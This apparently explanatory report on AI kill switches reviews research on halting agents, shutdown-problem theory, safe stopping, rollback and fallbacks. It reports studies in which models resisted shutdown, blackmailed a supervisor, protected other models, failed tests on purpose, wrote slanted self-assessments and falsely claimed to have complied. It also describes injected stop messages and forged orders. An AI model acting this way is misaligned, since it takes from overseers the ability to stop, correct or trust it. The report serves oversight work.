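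The researchers tested four kinds of agent: an ordinary one that reads text, one that also sees images, one instructed to ignore stop messages on web pages, and one based on a model altered to remove its refusals. Each of the first three ran in turn on GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, and the fourth ran on a modified Qwen3.5. The stop message always appeared on the second page the agent visited. A trial counted as a success only if the agent stopped as soon as it met the message, before doing anything harmful.

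Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of message. The first was a handwritten command that used the same technique attackers use to hijack agents through web pages. The second was a legal warning in plain prose, and the third was a string of characters that a program had optimised against a smaller model. The fourth, AutoGuard, came from an automated search for wording that leads a model to conclude that its task is illegitimate. The researchers also tested each message on 250 harmless tasks, using an agent based on GPT-5.2.

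| Message on the page | Malicious agents halted, among those that hadn't already refused | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |

The first column of percentages averages over all models and kinds of agent, which hides large differences. AutoGuard halted 98% of the image-reading agents based on Grok-4.3, while Gemma 4 stopped only 9% of the time on average across the four messages. With no message on the page, agents based on either model almost always finished the harmful task, so how often a model refuses on its own doesn't predict how it will respond to a stop message. The altered model still halted 39% of the time with AutoGuard but almost never with the legal warning.

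An attacker can easily weaken stop messages by instructing the agent to ignore them, which cut AutoGuard's success rate to 16% and the handwritten command's to 8%. These messages may therefore work best against agents whose operators didn't expect them, including honest operators whose agents have gone wrong.

The damage to harmless agents is also serious. With GPT-5.2, AutoGuard halted about half of the malicious agents and reduced the share of harmless tasks completed by 57 percentage points. At those rates, if 1,000 agents visited a shop's website and ten were malicious, AutoGuard would halt five malicious agents and keep about 560 harmless ones from completing their tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the message only on sensitive pages, such as account settings and payment forms. The side effects don't matter if a site's owner wants to block all agents.

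These results are probably optimistic, because Lee and colleagues made sure the agent always encountered the message. If only half of malicious agents visited the right page and read the relevant part, AutoGuard's 47% would fall to about 24%. The researchers also ran each combination only once, tested only agents that browse the web, and didn't measure whether a halt prevented the harm.

The method also depends on a weakness that developers are trying to remove. An agent that obeys a stranger's order to stop may also obey a stranger's order to send money, so the kettle shop should want its own agent to ignore both. Lee and colleagues see their messages as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated channel for giving agents rules they must follow, but the operator of a malicious agent would have little reason to use such a channel.

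## Whether an agent will let itself be stopped

A stop order sent as text, whether posted on a web page or typed by an operator, works only if the agent obeys it. If the night clerk types "stop paying refunds", the model may output a confirmation and end its work, or it may request another payment. Theorists have argued since at least 2008 that capable agents might tend to keep going when told to stop, and researchers have more recently tested the models that companies use. When they write that an agent "wants" or "prefers" something, they usually mean only that it acts as if it did.

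### A reason to keep running

Suppose a developer built the refund agent to settle as many claims as possible. It has 40 claims waiting and settles ten an hour. If the clerk stops it after an hour, it settles ten claims instead of all 40, so it scores higher by continuing to run, even though the developer never gave it a survival instinct. The same would be true if its aim were to please customers or catch fraud, since a halted agent can do neither. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The idea that very different goals give a reason to take the same intermediate step is called instrumental convergence.

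Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised the idea in 2021. They showed, roughly, that where shutdown is final, avoiding it is the better choice under most possible goals. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and running on can lead to any of ten others. If a goal is chosen by ranking the eleven outcomes at random, shutdown will come first only one time in eleven.

But nobody picks an agent's goals at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that knowing what most possible goals would favour tells us little about what a particular agent will do. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes a similar objection to a later theorem, which assumes that training leaves an agent's behaviour in new situations completely open. If someone finds a pet albino snake unattended, the number of things they could do with it doesn't make them more likely to steal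 it. They have learned not to steal, and the lesson carries over to the new situation. An agent trained to follow instructions may likewise have learned something about obeying stop orders, even if it has never seen the particular order it is given.

So the argument shows that an agent has one reason to keep running, but not that this reason outweighs the others. The refund agent, for example, may also have learned to do what the shop asks.

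### When it pays to let a person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure how much a particular action is worth to them. The robot can act without asking, which includes disabling the switch, or switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

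Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act without asking | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the person stops the robot only when stopping helps. The robot loses nothing it should want to keep.

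Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Acting without asking is still worth 2, so it is better than waiting once e exceeds 0.4. If the person decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 1.

The more confident the robot is, the more reliable a person must be for the robot to defer to them. With equal stakes on both sides, a robot that thinks an action is more likely good than bad should act without waiting for the person if the person's error rate exceeds the chance that the action is bad. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good should therefore ignore anyone who errs more than 5% of the time, and at 99% the limit falls to 1%. A robot that is certain has no reason to wait for anyone who ever makes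 a mistake.

An agent is sometimes right to override people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They also model people as making fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which gives an agent more reason to wait for them on important decisions.

The shop's holders, from the earlier example, stop a faulty agent 70% of the time and a healthy one 2% of the time. With the same stakes of plus or minus 10, an agent does better to wait for one of them than to act alone, unless it is more than about 97% sure it is right. So people don't have to be especially good at spotting faults for a cautious agent to defer to them, provided they seldom stop it without cause. But a faulty agent may be very sure it is right. The refund agent that misread the policy on the Monday of the bad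 kettles would have been confident about all 25 payments.

The result also depends on the robot trying to serve the person. If its aim is to settle claims, it learns nothing from being switched off about how to settle more of them. Even a robot with the right aim can be hard to predict when it and the person each know something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) found that giving either of them more information can make the robot wait for the person more often or less often.

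In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a version in which the robot has to learn what the person wants from the person's choices. They prove that if the person reasons imperfectly, the robot will stay under supervision only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty. They note that standard neural networks produce a single best guess, which isn't enough.

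Benavoli and colleagues also find a problem in how developers collect people's choices. Developers commonly show people two answers from a model and make them pick the better one, but some pairs can't really be compared. A shop manager forced to choose between a generous reply and a strict one might pick the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday. The model would interpret this as carelessness, which is a reason to defer less. They would therefore let people answer that they can't compare the two.

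### Why usefulness gets in the way

Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show how these demands conflict under fairly ordinary assumptions about consistent preferences.

According to the first, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to keep it that way, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. The second case is also a nuisance, because a refund agent that scored better when halted might pay out absurd refunds to alarm the clerk into pressing the button.

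The second theorem suggests that an agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often care whether it is stopped, which limits the obvious remedy of making the agent indifferent. Suppose the refund agent is indifferent between being halted and settling ten claims. If it prefers settling eleven claims to settling ten, as a useful agent should, it must also prefer settling eleven to being halted. It could have no preference in either case only if it didn't compare being halted with running at all.

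According to the third theorem, an agent that cares about the future will give something up now to control the button later, and a more patient agent will give up more. Suppose an agent expects ten points a day from tomorrow for as long as it runs. If it values each day half as much as the day before, its whole future is worth 10 points today. If it values each day 90% as much, its future is worth 90, and it would give up as many as 90 points to avoid a certain shutdown tonight. Companies presumably favor patient agents, because they want agents that plan ahead.

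Thorstad replies that Thornley's theorems describe an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told. A request to stop gives a sensible agent evidence that carrying on will do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes also has a reason to comply. This is a good reply where the agent does care, but Thornley worries that developers don't yet know how to make sure it will.

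An agent can also learn to avoid the switch after being stopped repeatedly. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, someone shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore averages 0.5 points, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. A robot that could reach its shutdown button might learn to disable it.

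Whether interruptions change what a robot learns to do depends on its learning method. Sarsa, a standard method, updates its estimate of an action's value using what the robot actually did next, so interruptions lower the estimate. Q-learning, another standard method, uses the best action the robot could have taken next, so interruptions don't affect the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning robots can be interrupted repeatedly and still learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt them again, and that a small change to Sarsa has the same effect. The proof assumes a simple world that the robot explores over and over, so it is weak evidence about how a language model trained on thousands of stories about off switches would behave.

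Two proposed fixes change the agent's preferences directly. Thornley and others have trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, a neutrality that the second theorem seemed to rule out. As Thorstad describes the experiments, the agents collected coins in small grid games and could press a button to make the game last longer. The trained agents pressed it about half the time. Neutrality lowers performance, though. If a short game yields one coin and a long one yields 100, an ordinary agent collects 100 and a neutral one averages about 50.

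Benavoli and colleagues instead give the stop order strict priority over the task. Suppose the refund agent values obeying a stop order at 100 and each settled claim at 1. With 101 claims waiting, it does better by disobeying. Raising the 100 to a million only means that it takes a longer queue to make disobeying worthwhile. Under strict priority, no number of claims can outweigh the order, just as every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B in a dictionary. They acknowledge that this priority is hard to learn from people's choices. It would also make a forged order more powerful, so the agent would have to be good at telling who gave the order, which Ash failed to do when it obeyed an impostor.

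### What models do when someone tells them to stop

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether models resist shutdown. According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

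Those figures are for models that nobody had told to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to allow it, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown should take priority over everything else reduced its resistance to 2%.

The position of the instruction also mattered. Benavoli and colleagues report that most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This is odd because the system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which models are supposed to follow ahead of a user's messages.

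In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on less artificial material. They inserted a stop order into recordings of agents doing programming work and noted what the model did next. The order came in six versions, including a plain request to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer and a notice that the task had been cancelled. The model could ask a separate program to check the digital signature, which shows whether the order came from the real operator. It could then stop, postpone, refuse or carry on working.

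Across 63,000 trials with seven models, the rate of disobedience was 0.8% on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three. These rates are low compared with Schlatter's, but the experiments differ too much to show that models have improved.

The results were much worse without the signature check. The table gives figures for Terminal-Bench 2, the second set of tasks, where agents work by typing commands. The last column shows a further test, in which the researchers hid a fake stop order in a file or query result that the agent would read during its task.

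| Model | Disobeyed, with signature check | Disobeyed, without it | Stopped for a fake order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

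Without a way to check whether an order was genuine, the models that stopped readily for the operator also tended to stop for the forger. Fable 5 stopped for the operator only 23% of the time, but it obeyed only one of the 32 fake orders. It may have been treating unsigned orders as suspect, which the shop would want in other circumstances. A signature check seems an easy way to solve this problem, though the researchers didn't repeat the fake orders with the check in place.

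In the developer sessions, about 61% of the disobedient responses came after the model had asked for a check that confirmed the order was genuine. Some models gave reasons, such as that the task came first or was nearly finished. When one order warned that the agent had almost used up its computing budget and must stop, Kimi K3 responded that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. The notice that the task was cancelled produced the least disobedience in all three settings, presumably because it left nothing to finish. Anyone stopping an agent by message might do well to cancel the task at the same time.

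Many of the models gave no sign that they were refusing. In 77% of disobedient responses from the runs without a signature check, the model simply continued the work. An operator who watches for a refusal would miss most of the disobedient responses.

A small rate of disobedience also adds up when there are many agents. If each of 20 sub-agents independently ignores a stop order 3.6% of the time, the chance that at least one keeps running is 1 − 0.964^20, or about 52%. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance is still about 6%.

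### When the agent's own future is at stake

The orders in *ShutdownMod* mostly interrupted a task, but other experiments give the agent a more direct reason to object. In a test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and could infer from emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic tried 16 models in tests of this kind, and *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, even when explicitly told not to.

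Models may protect each other too. In a 2026 study that Rogelberg also covers, researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven acted to preserve the other model, for example by deceiving the user or disabling the shutdown. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human loyalty from their training data, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. The behavior is a problem for companies that use one model to monitor another, because the monitor may not report a fault if the report would get the other model shut down.

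*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It tested 15 models from six developers on 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement or report its own mistake. It counted any behaviour that prevented, delayed or reversed the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, including protesting and then complying.

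Agents did something of this kind in 26.4% of 6,944 runs. In 70% of those runs, or about 18% of the total, the step the person needed never happened. Rates varied widely even among models from the same developer, so a company can't judge a model by who made it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, and its Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 64%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, while its Claude Opus 5.5 was among the lowest.

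A single test isn't enough to show whether an agent will let itself be stopped. In *ShutdownMod*, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly everyone, including the forger. It seems to obey a direct order to stop, but often resists when someone leaves the decision to it, so operators should never ask an agent whether it should be shut down.

Zhang and colleagues also changed one feature of a scenario at a time. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of runs in which it blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. Agents resisted requests to give up access or computing power the most, at 69%, while resistance to shutdown requests was near the middle of the range. This is a problem for the shop because revoking a credential is one of its main switches. It is also a good reason to revoke the credential without asking the agent to hand it back.

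Some of the resistance seems to be aimed at preserving the agent itself. Agents that took a knowledge test gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. But some of the resistance is aimed at protecting the work. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, and in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. An employee might also have hesitated to delete those notes. This kind of resistance has a different remedy, since backing up the notes would remove the reason for it.

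Agents' statements were not reliable evidence of what they had done. In 35% of the resisting runs, the agent promised to take the step but never did, and in another 9% it claimed to have taken it already. This is another reason for the clerk to check the payment record.

The default also mattered. When a resisting agent had to carry out the step itself, the step failed to happen 82% of the time. When the step would happen unless the agent interfered, resisting agents blocked it less than half the time and mostly just objected. A shutdown is therefore less reliable if the agent has to perform it.

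### Contrived stories, suspected tests and muddled orders

Anthropic's blackmail research used an unlikely scenario, in which an AI system's inbox revealed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the system down at 5 p.m. In a summary reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), the company said it knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time. Thorstad objects that Schlatter's experiment was also limited, because it was a single study of a single task in which no serious harm was possible, and most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

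Thorstad challenges the claim that it will be hard to build competent agents that let people stop them before a catastrophe, and the experiments are indeed thin evidence for that claim. The shop only needs to know whether an ordinary agent sometimes carries on after an order to stop, and Thorstad doesn't expect even sceptics to dispute that some leading systems resist in some situations. The developer sessions in *ShutdownMod* are fairly hard to dismiss as contrived, since the work was real and only the stop order was added.

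More realistic scenarios don't always measure resistance to shutdown. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) placed 21 agents in everyday scenarios without malicious instructions and found that harmful choices were common. In one example, an agent that summarises hospital records is short of time and sends patients' files to an outside server to speed up the work. That is a good reason to want a kill switch, but it isn't evidence that the agent would resist one. Resisting shutdown or restrictions is only one of five motives in the scenarios, so the overall rate of harmful choices doesn't show how often agents resist shutdown.

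A second doubt is that models may recognise a test and behave differently. Zhang and colleagues note that in the blackmail research, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. If suspicion makes models behave better, tests understate the danger. The comparison can't prove that suspicion has this effect, because the researchers didn't control which runs the model found convincing.

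In other tests, suspicion of being tested mattered less. Zhang and colleagues could read the written reasoning of three models, two of which labeled almost every scenario a test in that reasoning and still resisted. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation reduced resistance only from 68% to 60%. Biyani and colleagues used two other models to judge how much each recording looked like a test. The benchmark tasks scored about 0.95 or more out of 1, while the developer sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for recordings of genuine use. Disobedience was about as common in the developer sessions as in the benchmarks. Suspicion probably changes some results a great deal, but it doesn't account for all the resistance.

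The most persuasive objection is that some of Schlatter's models may have been unsure whether the instruction to finish the problems took precedence over the warning that they would be shut down. A team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions explained how to comply. The models also stopped resisting entirely when the team told them it was shutting them down to wipe them and install a more capable system. If they had been trying to survive, that explanation should have made them resist more.

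Confusion doesn't explain why agents failed knowledge tests on purpose to avoid being replaced, or why some carried on after verifying a stop order. But it probably accounts for a good deal of the failure to stop, and it is the cause an operator can do most about. During an incident, the night clerk's order will be hasty and badly worded, and a refund that goes out anyway costs $40 whether the agent misunderstood the order or resisted it.

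### When the agent can reach the switch

Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. It has no information that anyone could turn it off and no way to prevent it, so its goals don't affect whether it stops. Shutdown resistance is a danger only when an agent's outputs can affect whether it is stopped. The payment service, for example, can revoke the refund agent's credential regardless of what the model outputs.

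An agent can interfere with a switch in less obvious ways than disabling it. In the simplest case, the stop order goes through the model, which can ignore it and keep working. The agent may have an account on the control program, or permission to create new credentials. It may also be able to influence the person who holds the switch. The blackmail in Anthropic's test required only an email account. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that persuaded its operator never to order a stop would get a perfect score in their test.

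An agent can also resist being stopped through the reports it writes. When Zhang and colleagues asked agents to assess themselves or advise on whether to keep them, 65% of the resistance took covert forms, such as a slanted recommendation. The agents usually submitted the report they had been asked for, so a check of which tools they had used caught only about a quarter of these cases. If the kettle shop's manager decides whether to stop the refund agent by reading the agent's daily summary, the agent can influence that decision without any access to the switch.

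The shop can look for these routes before it installs the agent. It should check whether the agent can log in to the control program, whether it can write freely to the switch holders, and whether the holders have any evidence that the agent didn't write. The answers may change whenever someone gives the agent a new tool. They may also be wrong from the start if the agent has credentials that the shop doesn't know about.

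Suppose the refund agent ignores 4% of stop messages, and the shop's separate control over payments fails 2% of the time because of ordinary faults. If the agent can't tamper with that control and the two failures are unrelated, both happen only 0.08% of the time. If an agent that ignores the message can also disable the control, the shop fails to stop it at least 4% of the time. Removing the agent's access to the control would then make failed stops about fifty times rarer, while switching to a model that ignores 3% of messages would reduce them by only about a quarter.

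## How to stop an agent without causing further harm, and when to restart it

A control that the refund agent can't tamper with will stop it reliably, but stopping it can also cause problems. It may leave a payment half made, or a customer with an email about a refund the shop never sent. Benavoli and colleagues would rank a stop order above any task, but they add, as does Perez, that the systems around the agent must be able to handle the halt.

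### A chemical plant and a parked train

A chemical plant is hard to stop because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. An operator who cuts the power or closes a valve at the wrong moment can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic gas release, the accidents the shutdown was meant to prevent. Plants therefore shut down in a set order under written procedures, with relief valves and physical containment in case a step fails. Even when a court halts dangerous work in an emergency, the US Occupational Safety and Health Act lets the employer wind it down "in a safe and orderly manner".

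Some machines become dangerous after they have stopped. Perez recounts how, in July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, a town in Quebec. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and, following the railway's instructions, its electrical breakers. The air brakes gradually lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

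The train was unsafe even when stationary because its brakes depended on a running engine. A halted agent can be unsafe in the same way. If the shop's program renews a hold on disputed payments every hour, shutting it down lets the hold lapse and the payments go out. Before treating "off" as the safe state, people should find out what the running program is preventing.

### Immediate and controlled stops

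Under the machinery standard IEC 60204-1, which Perez cites, a category 0 stop removes the power immediately, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt before removing it. Some escalators can do both. Washington's had a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which slowed the steps to a standstill within 60 inches. The emergency button stops an escalator at once and may knock someone over.

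In software, a category 0 stop kills the agent's program or switches off its machine. In a category 1 stop, the surrounding program blocks new actions, waits for responses to requests it has already sent, saves its records and then shuts down. The wait needs a time limit, such as 30 seconds, because a faulty program may never finish.

The choice between a controlled stop and an immediate kill depends mostly on what the agent might do next. If a shop's agent is issuing bad $40 refunds, a controlled stop might let one more through, but the shop will know where nearly every payment stands. If an agent is deleting records from the customer database, someone should kill it at once and clean up afterwards.

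An abrupt stop can also make the agent harder to restart. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested how five agent frameworks pick up interrupted work. LangGraph didn't repeat finished steps when it resumed after an orderly pause, but after Khan killed the program outright, it repeated work it had already recorded as done.

### Forty refunds, half of them under way

One Friday the refund agent is processing a batch of 40 refunds of $40 each. For each one it sends a payment request, marks the claim as paid and emails the customer. Halfway through, the clerk realises that the shop owes ten of the customers nothing, and orders a controlled stop.

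The surrounding program blocks new actions and waits 30 seconds, by which time all but two of the requests have an answer. The shop then revokes every credential the agent holds. Staff do the rest of the work from their own accounts, partly so that the records show who did what. Before switching off the rented machine, they copy its logs to a place the agent can't reach, because, as Perez warns, cutting the power can corrupt or destroy them.

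Next they list the refunds by how far each one got.

| State of the refund | Owed | Not owed | What the shop does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The customer has the money | 9 | 3 | Leaves the nine alone, considers asking the three to repay |
| The payment service has accepted it but not paid | 4 | 2 | Lets the four through, cancels the two |
| The agent sent a request and got no answer | 1 | 1 | Finds out what happened first |
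| The agent hadn't started | 16 | 4 | Pays the 16 by hand, refuses the four |

The stop saved at least $240, from the two cancelled payments and the four that never began. It also made 16 customers with valid claims wait. Reversing the whole batch would have been a mistake, since 13 of the 18 confirmed payments were correct.

The shop's own records can't settle the two unanswered requests, because the agent marked each claim "paid" as soon as it sent the request. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, never treats a timeout, a missing reply or a dead program as evidence that an action didn't happen. Its program writes a note of each intended action before sending it, so if there is no note, the program sent nothing. If there is a note and proof that sending never began, the shop can safely drop the action. Otherwise the outcome stays unknown until the outside service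 supplies a receipt or some other proof.

The clerk therefore shouldn't just retry the payment to the customer who is owed $40. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed, repeating the action has no further effect, or the receiving service can recognise a duplicate. The clerk should be able to find out what happened by looking up both payments by reference number.

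Reversing actions is an old problem in databases. *POLAR* (2026) traces current methods for agents to the "saga", which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. In a saga, each step of a long job has a matching action that compensates for it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this to agents, with the pairs set in advance so that the model doesn't have to work out how to undo each action. It logs every action and undoes the most recent first, because later steps build on earlier ones. If the agent opened a shop account for a customer and then added $10 of credit, the shop has to remove the credit before it closes the account.

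A reversal is a new action and can go wrong like any other. According to *POLAR*, existing systems let people audit a rollback only after it has run. The shop would do better to have someone read the list of reversals before any of them run, especially if the software that made the mistake also wrote the list.

Finally, the shop has to check that nothing is still running, including sub-agents and scheduled jobs. A-Team Insight, which covers technology in capital markets, points out that features that keep a service available can defeat a stop. When one data centre goes offline, for example, traffic may move to another region.

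A short gap in payments is weak evidence that the agent has stopped. If it usually issues about one refund every half hour, at random times, it would issue none in a given ten minutes 72% of the time. Ninety minutes without a refund would be fairly strong evidence, since there is only a 5% chance of that happening while the agent is still running. Sending in a fake claim and checking whether anything responds is quicker.

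### What nobody can undo

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's internal state, which a program can always roll back, from the changes the agent has made in the world. It counts an action as irreversible if nothing compensates for it or if compensating costs too much. By that definition, the three bad refunds that reached customers may be irreversible. If chasing each refund takes $25 of staff time and half the customers repay, the shop spends $25 per refund to recover an average of $20.

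The shop can't reverse other effects at any price, such as a customer having read an email or a stranger having received a customer database. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and they take several days to regain their capacity.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability it found and says undoing outside effects, such as payments, is rarer still. If an operator discovers that someone planted a false record in an agent's memory, most of the surveyed systems can't identify which decisions relied on it, so the operator has no definite list of what to repair.

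Delaying actions before they take effect, as suggested earlier for deletions, would prevent some of these losses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system called Cordon, which holds an agent's outgoing actions in a staging area until they pass a check. If the shop had held Friday's refunds for an hour, it could have canceled all the bad ones. Perez also recommends keeping offline copies of essential records and practicing how to restore them.

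### Running the shop without the agent

While the agent is off, customers keep writing in about broken kettles. The shop owes about 20 refunds on a normal day, which one clerk can handle in two hours at six minutes each. A retailer with 5,000 refunds a day would need 500 hours, or more than 60 clerks on eight-hour shifts. It probably no longer employs that many, and a manager who knows that will hesitate to stop the agent.

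A fallback can provide less than the normal service. Perez proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI-related interruption, such as enough to triage patients or authorise payments. The large retailer might handle only the most urgent tenth of its refunds, which would take six or seven people. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, also advises organisations to plan for a shutdown, which could disrupt work around the world.

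The fallback also has to be independent of the AI that failed. Switching to a second company's agent doesn't help if it runs on the same model, and helps little if both agents read the same ambiguous policy page. Staff can also depend on the AI in less obvious ways. If they are used to asking the AI assistant how to issue a refund, stopping it also removes their instructions for issuing one themselves.

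*Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, an essay about sectors such as chemicals and healthcare, distinguishes real fallbacks from fake ones. With a real fallback, staff know when to take over and have drilled the procedure, and managers have watched them keep the system within safe limits without AI. A fake one is only a plan in a slide deck, based on the assumption that everyone will "just switch to manual". The kettle shop could test its fallback by turning the agent off for one weekday afternoon.

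### The switch as a target and a cause of outages

Some critics think a kill switch would do more harm than the agents it is supposed to stop. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue in *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, July 2026) that forcing companies to build one wouldn't fix the problem its supporters worry about and would create new dangers to critical infrastructure. They want rules on testing, security by design and resilience instead.

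In *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, O'Grady (2026) calls a mandatory kill switch a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will look for and defenders will have to guard. He admits that the comparison with the Clipper chip has limits, since the chip's flaw threatened private messages, while a kill switch threatens only whether a system stays online. Going offline would be a nuisance for a kettle shop, but it could itself be a disaster if the agent helps run a power grid.

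An attacker can press a switch or sabotage it so that it fails when needed. The Triton malware at the Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 was an attempt at sabotage. If it had stayed hidden, the plant might have kept running through a dangerous fault. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institution over the malware, though Perez notes that no court has ruled on who was responsible.

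The Triton malware is good evidence that skilled attackers target safety systems, but it gives little reason to think plants would be better off without those systems. The accidental shutdown that exposed the malware was the safety controllers' own fail-safe response.

A switch can also cause an outage with no attacker involved. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, used a kill switch on a rule to turn off an internal testing tool (Cloudflare, 2025). Its staff followed the standard procedure and had used the switch many times, but never on this type of rule. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but later code tried to read the rule's results, which did not exist, and crashed because of a bug that had gone undetected for years. The change had spread to the whole network within seconds, and websites accounting for about 28% of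 the traffic Cloudflare handles returned errors for up to 25 minutes.

If Cloudflare had tried the switch on a random 1% of its servers first, the error would have hit roughly 0.3% of its traffic, and automated alerts would probably have caught it within about three minutes. In an emergency, there may not be time for such a test. Suppose a company has 100 faulty agents, each taking 20 actions a minute. If it stops one and waits three minutes before stopping the other 99, those 99 take another 5,940 actions. The company should therefore test the switch on every type of agent during drills, so that it can safely stop all of them at once in an emergency.

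The other replies to the critics are about design. The measures recommended earlier against impostors, such as a key that can only pause payments, also limit what an attacker can do. Putting the switch in a control layer outside the agent, as TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes, limits an attacker too, because someone who hijacks the agent still can't disable the switch. With a working fallback, an attacker gains less by stopping the agent because the shop can manage without it.

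These measures largely address the criticism where a company holds a switch over its own agents. They address it less well where one body can switch off a model that thousands of organisations use, because the switch's broad reach makes it valuable to an attacker.

### Containment or halting

Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, claims that kill switches no longer work but that containment, which limits what an agent can reach and how far a fault can spread, still does. The PocketOS deletion supports this view, because nobody could have stopped the agent in nine seconds, but backups on separate storage saved the company's data.

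Friday's batch is a counterexample because the agent crossed no boundary. Every bad refund went through the one account the agent was supposed to use, for an amount it was allowed to pay. The shop saved its $240 only because someone halted the agent.

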